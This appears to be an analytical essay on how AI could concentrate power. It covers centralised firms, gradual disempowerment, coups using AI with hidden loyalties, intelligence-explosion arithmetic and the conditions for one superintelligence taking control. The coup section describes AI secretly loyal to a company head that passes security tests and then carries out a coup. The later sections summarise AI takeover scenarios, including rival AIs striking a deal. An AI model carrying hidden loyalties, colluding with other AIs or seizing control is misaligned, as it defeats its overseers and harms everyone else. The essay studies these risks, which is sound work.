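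A group such as a trade union or a city library service could afford to share that hardware and run a model that no AI company could switch off. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $11,700 a month. They could serve about 9,200 people at OpenAI's ratio of one chip to 1,150 users, which works out to $1.27 a month each. Even if members used the model ten times as heavily, they would each pay less than for a ChatGPT Plus subscription. These figures leave out the engineers' pay, and a small group would probably use its chips less efficiently than OpenAI does.

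Such groups no longer have to choose a Chinese model. The Next Web reported that Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo may still be good enough for a shop's help desk.

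These models give users more choice of developer but hardly any more choice of hardware. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, and Anthropic rents some of it. A customer who leaves Anthropic to run Ergo on Amazon's cloud is now renting from Amazon directly. A European hospital that runs Mistral's model in its own building is more independent, but it will probably use Nvidia chips that TSMC made in Taiwan, and it cannot easily replace either company.

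Restricting chip sales works slowly, however. A server the hospital already owns will keep running its model for years after a government stops the sale of new chips, although newer models may need more powerful machines. If the hospital uses an API instead, it could lose its model the same evening the provider receives an order to cut off access.

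## Could power concentrate in a few people while everyone keeps access?

Power could end up with a few people even if everyone kept a chatbot and no superintelligence took over. Companies could use AI to move decisions from local staff to headquarters. Governments and employers could stop needing the soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers they now depend on. A small group could also use AI to stage a coup. Any of these could happen while the AI that ordinary people use keeps getting better.

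### Decisions could move to headquarters

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could get the information, because it is "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". A shopkeeper might know that a delivery truck is about to leave half empty, or that a regular customer buys only peppermint ice cream. Such facts change constantly, and people know many things they would struggle to put into words. Hayek concluded that decisions should be made by the people who know the local circumstances first-hand.

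In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research book, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. First, it turns local knowledge into data that a headquarters can own and copy. Walmart's head office can now learn from sales records what only the shopkeeper used to know, and a model can pick up an expert's habits from transcripts of the expert at work. Second, AI lets headquarters process far more information at once. Some estimates put conscious human reasoning as low as 60 bits per second, while models in 2025 could take in hundreds of pages in one go.

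Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the property-rights theory of the firm to work out who should own what. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the cases the contract leaves out. Ownership also affects effort. A manager who owns her café would still have a business if she fell out with the chain whose brand she uses, so she has a reason to spend time learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If the chain owned the café, she would lose the benefit of that work when she left.

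The simplest version of their model has a headquarters and two local managers, and the result depends on two numbers. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Central ownership is sure to create more value when

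λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose an extra hour spent learning local tastes is worth $60 when a manager works with headquarters. If α is 0.2, the hour is worth $12 when she works alone. The parties share the proceeds using the Shapley value, a rule that pays each of them their average contribution across every order in which they could have joined the business. If the manager owns her café, the rule credits her with a sixth of the $60 and half of the $12, or $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but she gets a sixth of $60 multiplied by λ. That comes to $15 if λ is 1.5 and $20 if it is 2. The break-even point is 1.6, as the formula predicts. (She also gets a share of what all three parties produce together, but it is the same in both cases.)

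In Hayek's world, headquarters can own the cafés but not the managers' knowledge. Each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, so owning both cafés gives headquarters no advantage when it works with only one manager. It is therefore better for the managers to own their cafés. Once AI can record what they know, headquarters can own that knowledge too, and the formula applies again.

A larger version of the model limits how many cafés headquarters can coordinate. If it can handle K cafés out of N, the condition becomes

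λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With α still at 0.2, a chain of 100 cafés would need a λ of about 12 if its headquarters could coordinate only ten of them, but about 1.2 if AI let headquarters coordinate all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Some retailers took decisions away from their stores long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies gave store managers instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided which items each store would stock and how much of each.

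Large retailers also grew at the expense of small ones. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, the average share held by an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested heavily in information technology also grew, mainly in sales rather than employees.

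These trends fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence that AI will have the same effect. Most of them began decades before ChatGPT, and cheap imports or permissive merger rules could also have helped large retailers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue as AI becomes more powerful. They suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers, which would provide much better evidence.

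Large firms can also centralise their decisions without a small group controlling the economy. If 5,000 rival chains all ran their shops from headquarters, many shop managers would lose power, but control would still be divided among 5,000 companies. A small group would gain control only if the chains merged or one supplier's AI made the decisions for all of them. Fewer, larger firms could still gain political power, since they can afford more lobbying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI companies could influence public debate by choosing what people see when they search for information. They also worry that people may invest less in education if AI makes their skills less valuable, and that this could weaken democracy.

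In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the chapter, the economist Goldfarb points out that knowledge could also flow the other way, from headquarters to local owners. A franchise's manual already spells out many local decisions, but its headquarters' expertise in marketing and supply chains is hard to write down. If AI gave that expertise to a restaurant owner, she could forecast demand and manage her stock without the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation challenge as teams without it.

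Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but they expect central ownership to win where coordination matters a lot. An independent café with excellent AI still cannot buy coffee beans in bulk for 500 cafés or offer a brand that tourists recognise. Goldfarb's argument is stronger for businesses that mainly sell expertise, such as bookkeeping or design, because AI could supply much of what a large firm offers its staff.

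Goldfarb also argues that small businesses can get the benefits of coordination without joining a large firm. Online platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace handle payments and logistics for millions of sellers, who still decide what to sell and how. But the platform sets the fees and can remove a seller, so this is another case of wide access with limited control. Sellers have more power if they can easily take their customers to another platform.

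Altman has predicted that one person will build a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this would be a sign of centralisation, because one person would make decisions that used to involve thousands. Goldfarb replies that it could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation, because an individual could compete with a large corporation. The answer would depend on how many people built such companies and what happened to the firms they competed with.

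Headquarters may also never get all the knowledge it needs. An opinion piece in Khaleej Times quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics", which suggests that even an extremely powerful language model might miss it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that people are still better at reading faces and handling rare cases, and that local decisions are faster when milliseconds matter. Voters may also insist on human judges, or pass laws that keep data out of central databases. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. Even without perfect knowledge, headquarters can take over a decision if it does better overall than the people it replaces. For example, a chain can profit from a central ordering system even if it sometimes orders the wrong ice cream.

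### Governments and firms could stop needing people

Dean Ball works on an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Ball argues that political power, even a dictator's, has always depended on the cooperation of large numbers of people. Soldiers and police must follow orders, officials must carry out policy, and workers must be willing to pay the taxes that fund it all. Governments have therefore had to bargain with their populations.

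AI could remove the need for that bargain. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could replace most officials, and taxes on data centres could replace taxes on wages. Ball warns that people could lose their power even if they kept voting and their constitution stayed the same, because their rulers would have less reason to respect the votes or the constitution.

Ball compares the American founders' idea of government to the solar system, where moons orbit planets and planets orbit the sun. The founders accepted some concentration of power but set the powerful against one another so that none could dominate. Ball does not conclude that power should be as dispersed as possible, and by the founders' standard, whether everyone has AI matters less than whether anyone can stop the people with the most AI from dominating.

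*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anybody is trying to seize power. It argues that people influence institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly by being needed. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and you can pay for it because somebody wants your work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for more than a century. An economy like that has to produce much of what ordinary people want, even though no one directs it to.

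Once AI can do most jobs, employers will be under pressure to use it. A firm that insists on careful human oversight may lose business to faster competitors. Training an expert takes years, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the chips it runs on. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage laws for people but not for AI. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer people to hire.

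People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others. A company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of the savings lobbying against laws to protect workers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to everyone else, and could use AI to influence what its citizens think.

People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which workers earn $60. AI raises output to $1,000 but cuts total wages to $50, and the government pays out $150 in benefits. People now have $200, more than three times as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 20%. Three-quarters of their income also depends on a government that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, which they call absolute disempowerment,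 AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power people lose could pass to AI systems rather than to a small group. A few owners or officials would gain it only if they could still direct those systems, which might work too fast for anyone to supervise.

### How replaceable are people?

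These arguments depend on AI being able to replace people almost completely, which is more plausible for some jobs than for others. Officials are the easiest to imagine replacing, since they mostly read, write and apply rules. The Bun rewrite showed how fast AI can do this kind of work when somebody can check the result. But no test suite can check whether an asylum decision is right, so a government would have to accept mistakes or keep people to catch them.

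Soldiers and police are harder to replace because much of their work is physical. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig noted in 2025 that people could still fold laundry and button a shirt more reliably than machines. A drone doesn't need to be able to search a house or calm a crowd to kill someone. A ruler might therefore be able to fight a war without soldiers well before machines could replace a city's police.

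Governments can already manage without much income tax if they have enough oil. Many oil-rich states are autocracies, which supports Ball's argument. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but its government still needs people as workers, officials and soldiers. There is no precedent yet for a government that needs its people for none of these things.

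Ordinary people could lose most of their influence long before the last human job disappeared, because the remaining leverage would belong to a small and well-paid group. Suppose a ruler replaces an army of 100,000 soldiers with drones that need 5,000 technicians. The ruler still needs human cooperation, because the drones stop flying if the technicians refuse to work. But it is much easier to reward or watch 5,000 people than 100,000.

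People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out the conflict that would probably slow it down. For example, workers who expect AI to replace them might strike or vote for restrictions while employers still need them. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI. This break could come before the AI itself.

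Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop the process, because each institution they could use to resist would be under pressure from the others. Voters could ask the government to protect jobs, for example, but the companies replacing workers would have more money to influence both the government and the voters.

Jedlička is right that disempowerment is not inevitable, but this does not show that resistance would succeed. Its chances depend heavily on timing. A general strike is a serious threat only while employers need workers, so people would have to act before they had lost much.

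Rising incomes could persuade them to wait. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans keep voting and the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses what to invest in and shapes what everyone else believes.

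Hadshar also doubts that existing checks and balances would work against people with vast AI workforces, according to a summary by Qureshi, who interviewed her. These checks evolved over centuries to restrain people working at human speed. A court that takes eight months to rule on one government order cannot do much about an agency that issues a thousand a day. Courts could use AI to work faster, but a $20 subscription would not make them fast enough. They would need systems about as good as the government's and enough computing power to run them.

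### A small group could seize power

A coup normally needs many helpers, and any of them can refuse to take part or warn somebody. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, describe three ways AI could make a coup possible with very few helpers or none. They are concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

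A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. This would be most dangerous in the military, but AI in civilian departments could also help a leader monitor opponents and censor the press. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace anyone who went on strike, and even the coup's own supporters, leaving nobody who could easily threaten the regime from within.

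One defence is to build military AI that refuses illegal orders. Governments may not want to buy AI that can refuse their orders, though, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Since the Pentagon wanted Claude for lawful purposes, it might accept a system that refused only unlawful orders. But someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful, and a president planning a coup would want to make that decision.

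**AI with hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The company might sell robots to the army that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once in service. Since a company can run a huge number of copies of one system, it would only need to compromise a few systems to control an entire AI workforce.

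Such a plot would be hard to carry out while humans still did much of the research, because any of them might find the hidden instructions and report them. It would get easier as AI took over. The plotter would also have to trust the AI. A system able to deceive the army's inspectors could probably deceive the plotter too, and a rehearsal to check its loyalty might expose the plot.

**Exclusive access to the best AI.** A few people in a company or government could keep an extremely capable model for themselves. They could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, win people over and break into computer systems until they were strong enough to stage a coup. Everyone else might still have last year's model, and find it very useful, without knowing that a better one existed.

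This route needs a large lead, and the leading companies do not seem to have one. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another, so a plotter at one company would face rivals with similar AI. But she considers it especially dangerous if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly, because a lead of a few months could then become a much bigger advantage. She also expects every country's military to eventually depend entirely on AI for its defence, which would give a plotter who controlled the AI a way into the military.

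Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that taking over a country by force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI that acts on its own, so his argument applies only partly to human plotters. Unlike a rogue AI or the head of a company, a president already commands the armed forces and has legal authority over them.

A national coup would not by itself give anyone control of the world. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best strategy for someone seeking to rule the world might be to take over the country with the most advanced AI first, then use its lead in AI against other countries. That second step would also be difficult, and other countries would have strong reasons to resist.

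To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies set rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company's AI runs the whole army. These measures spread power among organisations strong enough to check one another, which giving a billion people access to a chatbot would not do.

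### What the 23% estimate is worth

Forethought's newsletter also published nonplus's estimate of a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. National leaders are involved in more than half of that risk. The routes rated most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of democracies in AI, and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

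Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the night of the government's order in June 2026, which supports that reasoning. A hidden loyalty would be harder for a government to stop because it is meant to go unnoticed. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger of hidden loyalties comes from company leaders. A government that used the company's own AI to monitor the company might get no warning.

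The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, so it is not an overall forecast. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first came true, would put the chance of a few people taking control in this way at about 9%. They would then have to add the chance of a few people taking control with less capable AI, or with AI that was not fully reliable.

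The estimate also rests largely on guesses, and small changes in them can change it a lot. If a route to power has four steps and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance if the earlier steps succeed, the route has a 6% chance of succeeding. At 70% per step, the chance is 24%. No past event shows which figure is closer, since nobody has had a superintelligence to use in a coup. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it rests on the observable fact that governments have armies and police forces and companies do not.

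The limit of 25 people also excludes many of the futures described above. If 500 executives and officials directed all the AI that mattered, their rule would not count towards the 23%, even though everyone else would have lost control over that AI.

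## How could a single superintelligence come to control everything?

One AI system could take control of everything if AI began improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became an overwhelming advantage before anyone could respond. AI already seems to be speeding up research at one leading laboratory, perhaps by a factor of two. That is probably too little to produce such an advantage, and the leader would still have to overcome rivals who could join forces against it.

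### From Good to "AI 2027"

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes his prediction that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

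Good's argument leaves open whether one machine would reach superintelligence alone or thousands would reach it together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, addressed this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that a machine could use its intelligence to improve itself, much as a company reinvests its profits, and that its growth would depend on the returns. He thought one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

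In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom linked political control to how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it took days, the first project to start would probably finish before any other had begun, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it took decades, ideas would spread and many projects would advance together.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", which turns the argument into a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its research during 2027, with a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, close behind. In one of the two endings, the companies' AIs make a deal and build a joint successor, which takes over the world. So a single ruling AI could come from a deal between rivals as well as from one rival's victory.

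The argument has five steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress in AI speeds up as a result.
3. The leading developer's edge over its rivals grows.
4. The edge becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The leading AI, or whoever directs it, stops its rivals from catching up.

The last step could lead to very different worlds. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) describes an AI that follows an impersonal system of values instead of any person's orders, and whose first act is to prevent anyone from building a rival. It might then only keep dangerous AI from appearing, or it might run everything. Borretti distinguishes this from a "world state", in which the AI takes over but obeys its operator. All five steps are the same in both cases, so evidence about them does little to show whether a person would be in charge at the end.

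### What a lead is worth

Suppose the capability of AI doubles every T months, and the leader is L months ahead of a rival. The leader has then had L/T more doublings than the rival, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

With a lead of four months, the result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time (T) | How far ahead the leader is |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
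| 1 month | 16 times |

A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster, but if the doubling time stays constant, so does the ratio between the leader's capability and the rival's. If capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, the leader has 8 units of capability when the rival has 4, and 16 when the rival has 8. After ten years both are enormously more capable, but the leader still has exactly twice the rival's capability.

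The leader's advantage can grow in two ways. First, the leader can progress faster than its rivals. If it doubled its capability every three months and a rival took four, its advantage would double every year. Second, progress can accelerate for everyone, so that a constant four-month lead amounts to more and more doublings.

### When progress feeds on itself

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson worked out when such an acceleration would happen. They assume that AI can do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from better software.

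In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes three papers, but two researchers can write those in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

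Progress slows down if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the researchers need three months for the second and four and a half for the third. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

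They express the condition with one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady at 1, and slows below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

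Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, four months behind. The table counts completed doublings for the example in which the series adds up to eight months.

| Months since the leader automated its research | Leader's AI researchers | Rival's AI researchers | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 times |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 8 times |
| 7 | 128 | 2 | 64 times |
| 7.5 | 512 | 4 | 128 times |
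| 7.9 | 32,768 | 4 | 8,192 times |

The rival is never more than four months behind, yet the leader's advantage grows without limit as the eighth month approaches.

Real progress could not become infinite, because there is a limit to how much software can get out of a fixed set of chips. At some point r would have to fall below 1, and at the physical limit it would be zero. The rival would reach that limit four months after the leader, and its software would then be equally good. The leader would therefore have to use its enormous advantage before the rival caught up.

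If r is below 1, the leader's advantage shrinks over time. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, a leader four months ahead would have about four times its rival's capability for most of the first year. By the leader's eighth doubling, more than two years in, it would have only twice its rival's capability. Even with progress slowing, both developers would have improved about 30-fold in the first year.

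Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For algorithms in general, the typical improvement was 28% a year, while the American programming workforce and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they consider this estimate especially rough. For image recognition, where the data are better, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the estimate was 0.8. Their overall guess was that r is between 1 and 4.

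### What could slow the loop down

An AI researcher still needs chips to test a good idea. The past figures come from years when the number of chips was growing fast, so some of the improvement in software may have come from having more chips. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the amount of hardware is fixed, which leaves the question open.

The size of this correction depends on how much labour matters compared with experiments. If they matter equally, multiplying the number of researchers by four only doubles the rate of discovery, and progress accelerates only if half of r is above 1. Halving the range of 1 to 4 for r gives 0.5 to 2, the same range that Eth and Davidson reached. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives experiments about two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. That cuts the returns to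 about a third and puts them below 1, so progress would slow. Experiments could partly settle the disagreement, for example by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute and measuring how much each discovers.

AI systems doing research might need fewer chips than human researchers do. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. AI could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear.

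Training time is another obstacle, because the largest runs take months. A leader four months ahead might finish only one more generation than its rival, however capable its AI. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If software became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. If each run were shorter than the last, training would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

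Developers can also make large gains without repeating pretraining, the longest stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good after pretraining. On a capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

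A follow-up study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, falls between the sceptics and those who expect almost unlimited progress. It predicts a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI passes the best humans in science and engineering, though by its own account guesswork strongly influences the result. The study relies heavily on estimates of r, while the more aggressive forecast behind "AI 2027" depends more on how long humans would take to build superhuman AI without AI's help.

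### Is AI research already speeding up?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal test results, staffing and compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

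Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other laboratories' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, so AI may speed up messier work less.

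*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the detailed analysis of this. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before.

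If AI doubled the overall rate of AI progress, it would have sped up researchers' own work by far more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of all progress normally comes from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, tripling the rate of discovery without extra chips takes nine times as much labour.

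Cotra puts the likely figure at about ten, because the easiest ideas are running out faster too. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12. The match may be a coincidence, since developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If both figures are roughly right, they support both sides of the debate, because AI can already do a great deal of research work, but a tenfold boost to labour has only doubled the pace, as one would expect if experiments were holding it back.

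Anthropic may instead have sped up because it benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, so each company sped up once.

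Two Epoch AI analyses fit this account. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to the same models. However, METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and it thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025 but AI matters more now. A further speed-up during 2027, with no new training method to explain it, would support METR's view.

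OpenAI's data support the same conclusion as Anthropic's. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The data have a similar weakness to Anthropic's, as they cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code.

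Part of this acceleration may reflect how slow OpenAI had been before. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, using chips it already had. If so, progress should slow again when OpenAI runs out of saved-up ideas.

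Evidence from Google DeepMind on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

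Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a growing share of the research and still only keep progress at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "self-improvement" more loosely than Good did. A company whose product is AI has a reason to credit AI with its success, so the internal measurements deserve more weight than the interview.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts much earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The update relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so it should not count as evidence separate from that estimate.

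Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Chips therefore limit progress less than many people thought, which makes a software-driven intelligence explosion more plausible. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

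These findings make the first two steps of the argument much more credible than they were a year earlier, but they are less informative about the third. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. At that rate, a laboratory with a four-month lead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If every leading laboratory now moves twice as fast, the doubling time is three months and the same lead makes the software about 2.5 times as efficient. The leader's advantage has grown, but it is still far smaller than those in the last rows of the table above.

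### From a lead to control

In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge set out what a single superintelligence would need in order to take control of everything. The table compares his conditions with what is known so far.

| Condition | What would favour a single winner | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the nearest rival | A long one | The top American laboratories are a few months apart |
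| Returns to self-improvement | Each round makes the next one faster | Uncertain, with r between about 0.5 and 2 |
| Length of one round | Much shorter than the lead | Large training runs still take months |
| Turning intelligence into power | Quick and easy | No precedent |
| Attack and defence | Attack is easier | Disputed |
| Rivals' response | They cannot work together | Untested |

Millidge leaned weakly against a single winner, mainly because the race is close and each round is slow. He also thought returns to research had been diminishing. METR's report, published ten months later, weakens his case on the second and third conditions but does not affect the last three.

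Intelligence does not automatically bring power. Millidge writes that the two are only loosely related among people, and that many brilliant people have no influence. AI might be better at turning intelligence into power, because its abilities are spread more evenly across subjects than any one person's. It would still need a way to take control, such as hacking, physical force, politics, money or deception.

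These routes work at different speeds. Elections happen every few years, and even a very profitable company would probably need more than a few months to outbid everyone else for chips and staff. A leader with a short lead would have to rely on the faster routes, whose success depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Millidge thinks computer security generally favours defenders, but he suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be an extremely good hacker. At least at first, its rivals could defend themselves with AI that was almost as good.

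The leader would also have to overcome all its rivals together. Suppose it has five equal rivals, each four months behind, whose strengths simply add up. If strength doubles every T months, the leader is 2^(4/T) times as strong as each rival, so it is stronger than all five combined only if T is below about 1.7. At a doubling time of three months, the leader would have about half their combined strength.

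The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| How the rivals respond | Strength the leader needs | Doubling time must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Each fights alone | Just over 1 | Any doubling time will do |
| They cooperate but waste half their strength | 2.5 | 3 months |
| They cooperate perfectly | 5 | 1.7 months |
| They cooperate perfectly, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength | 15 | 1 month |

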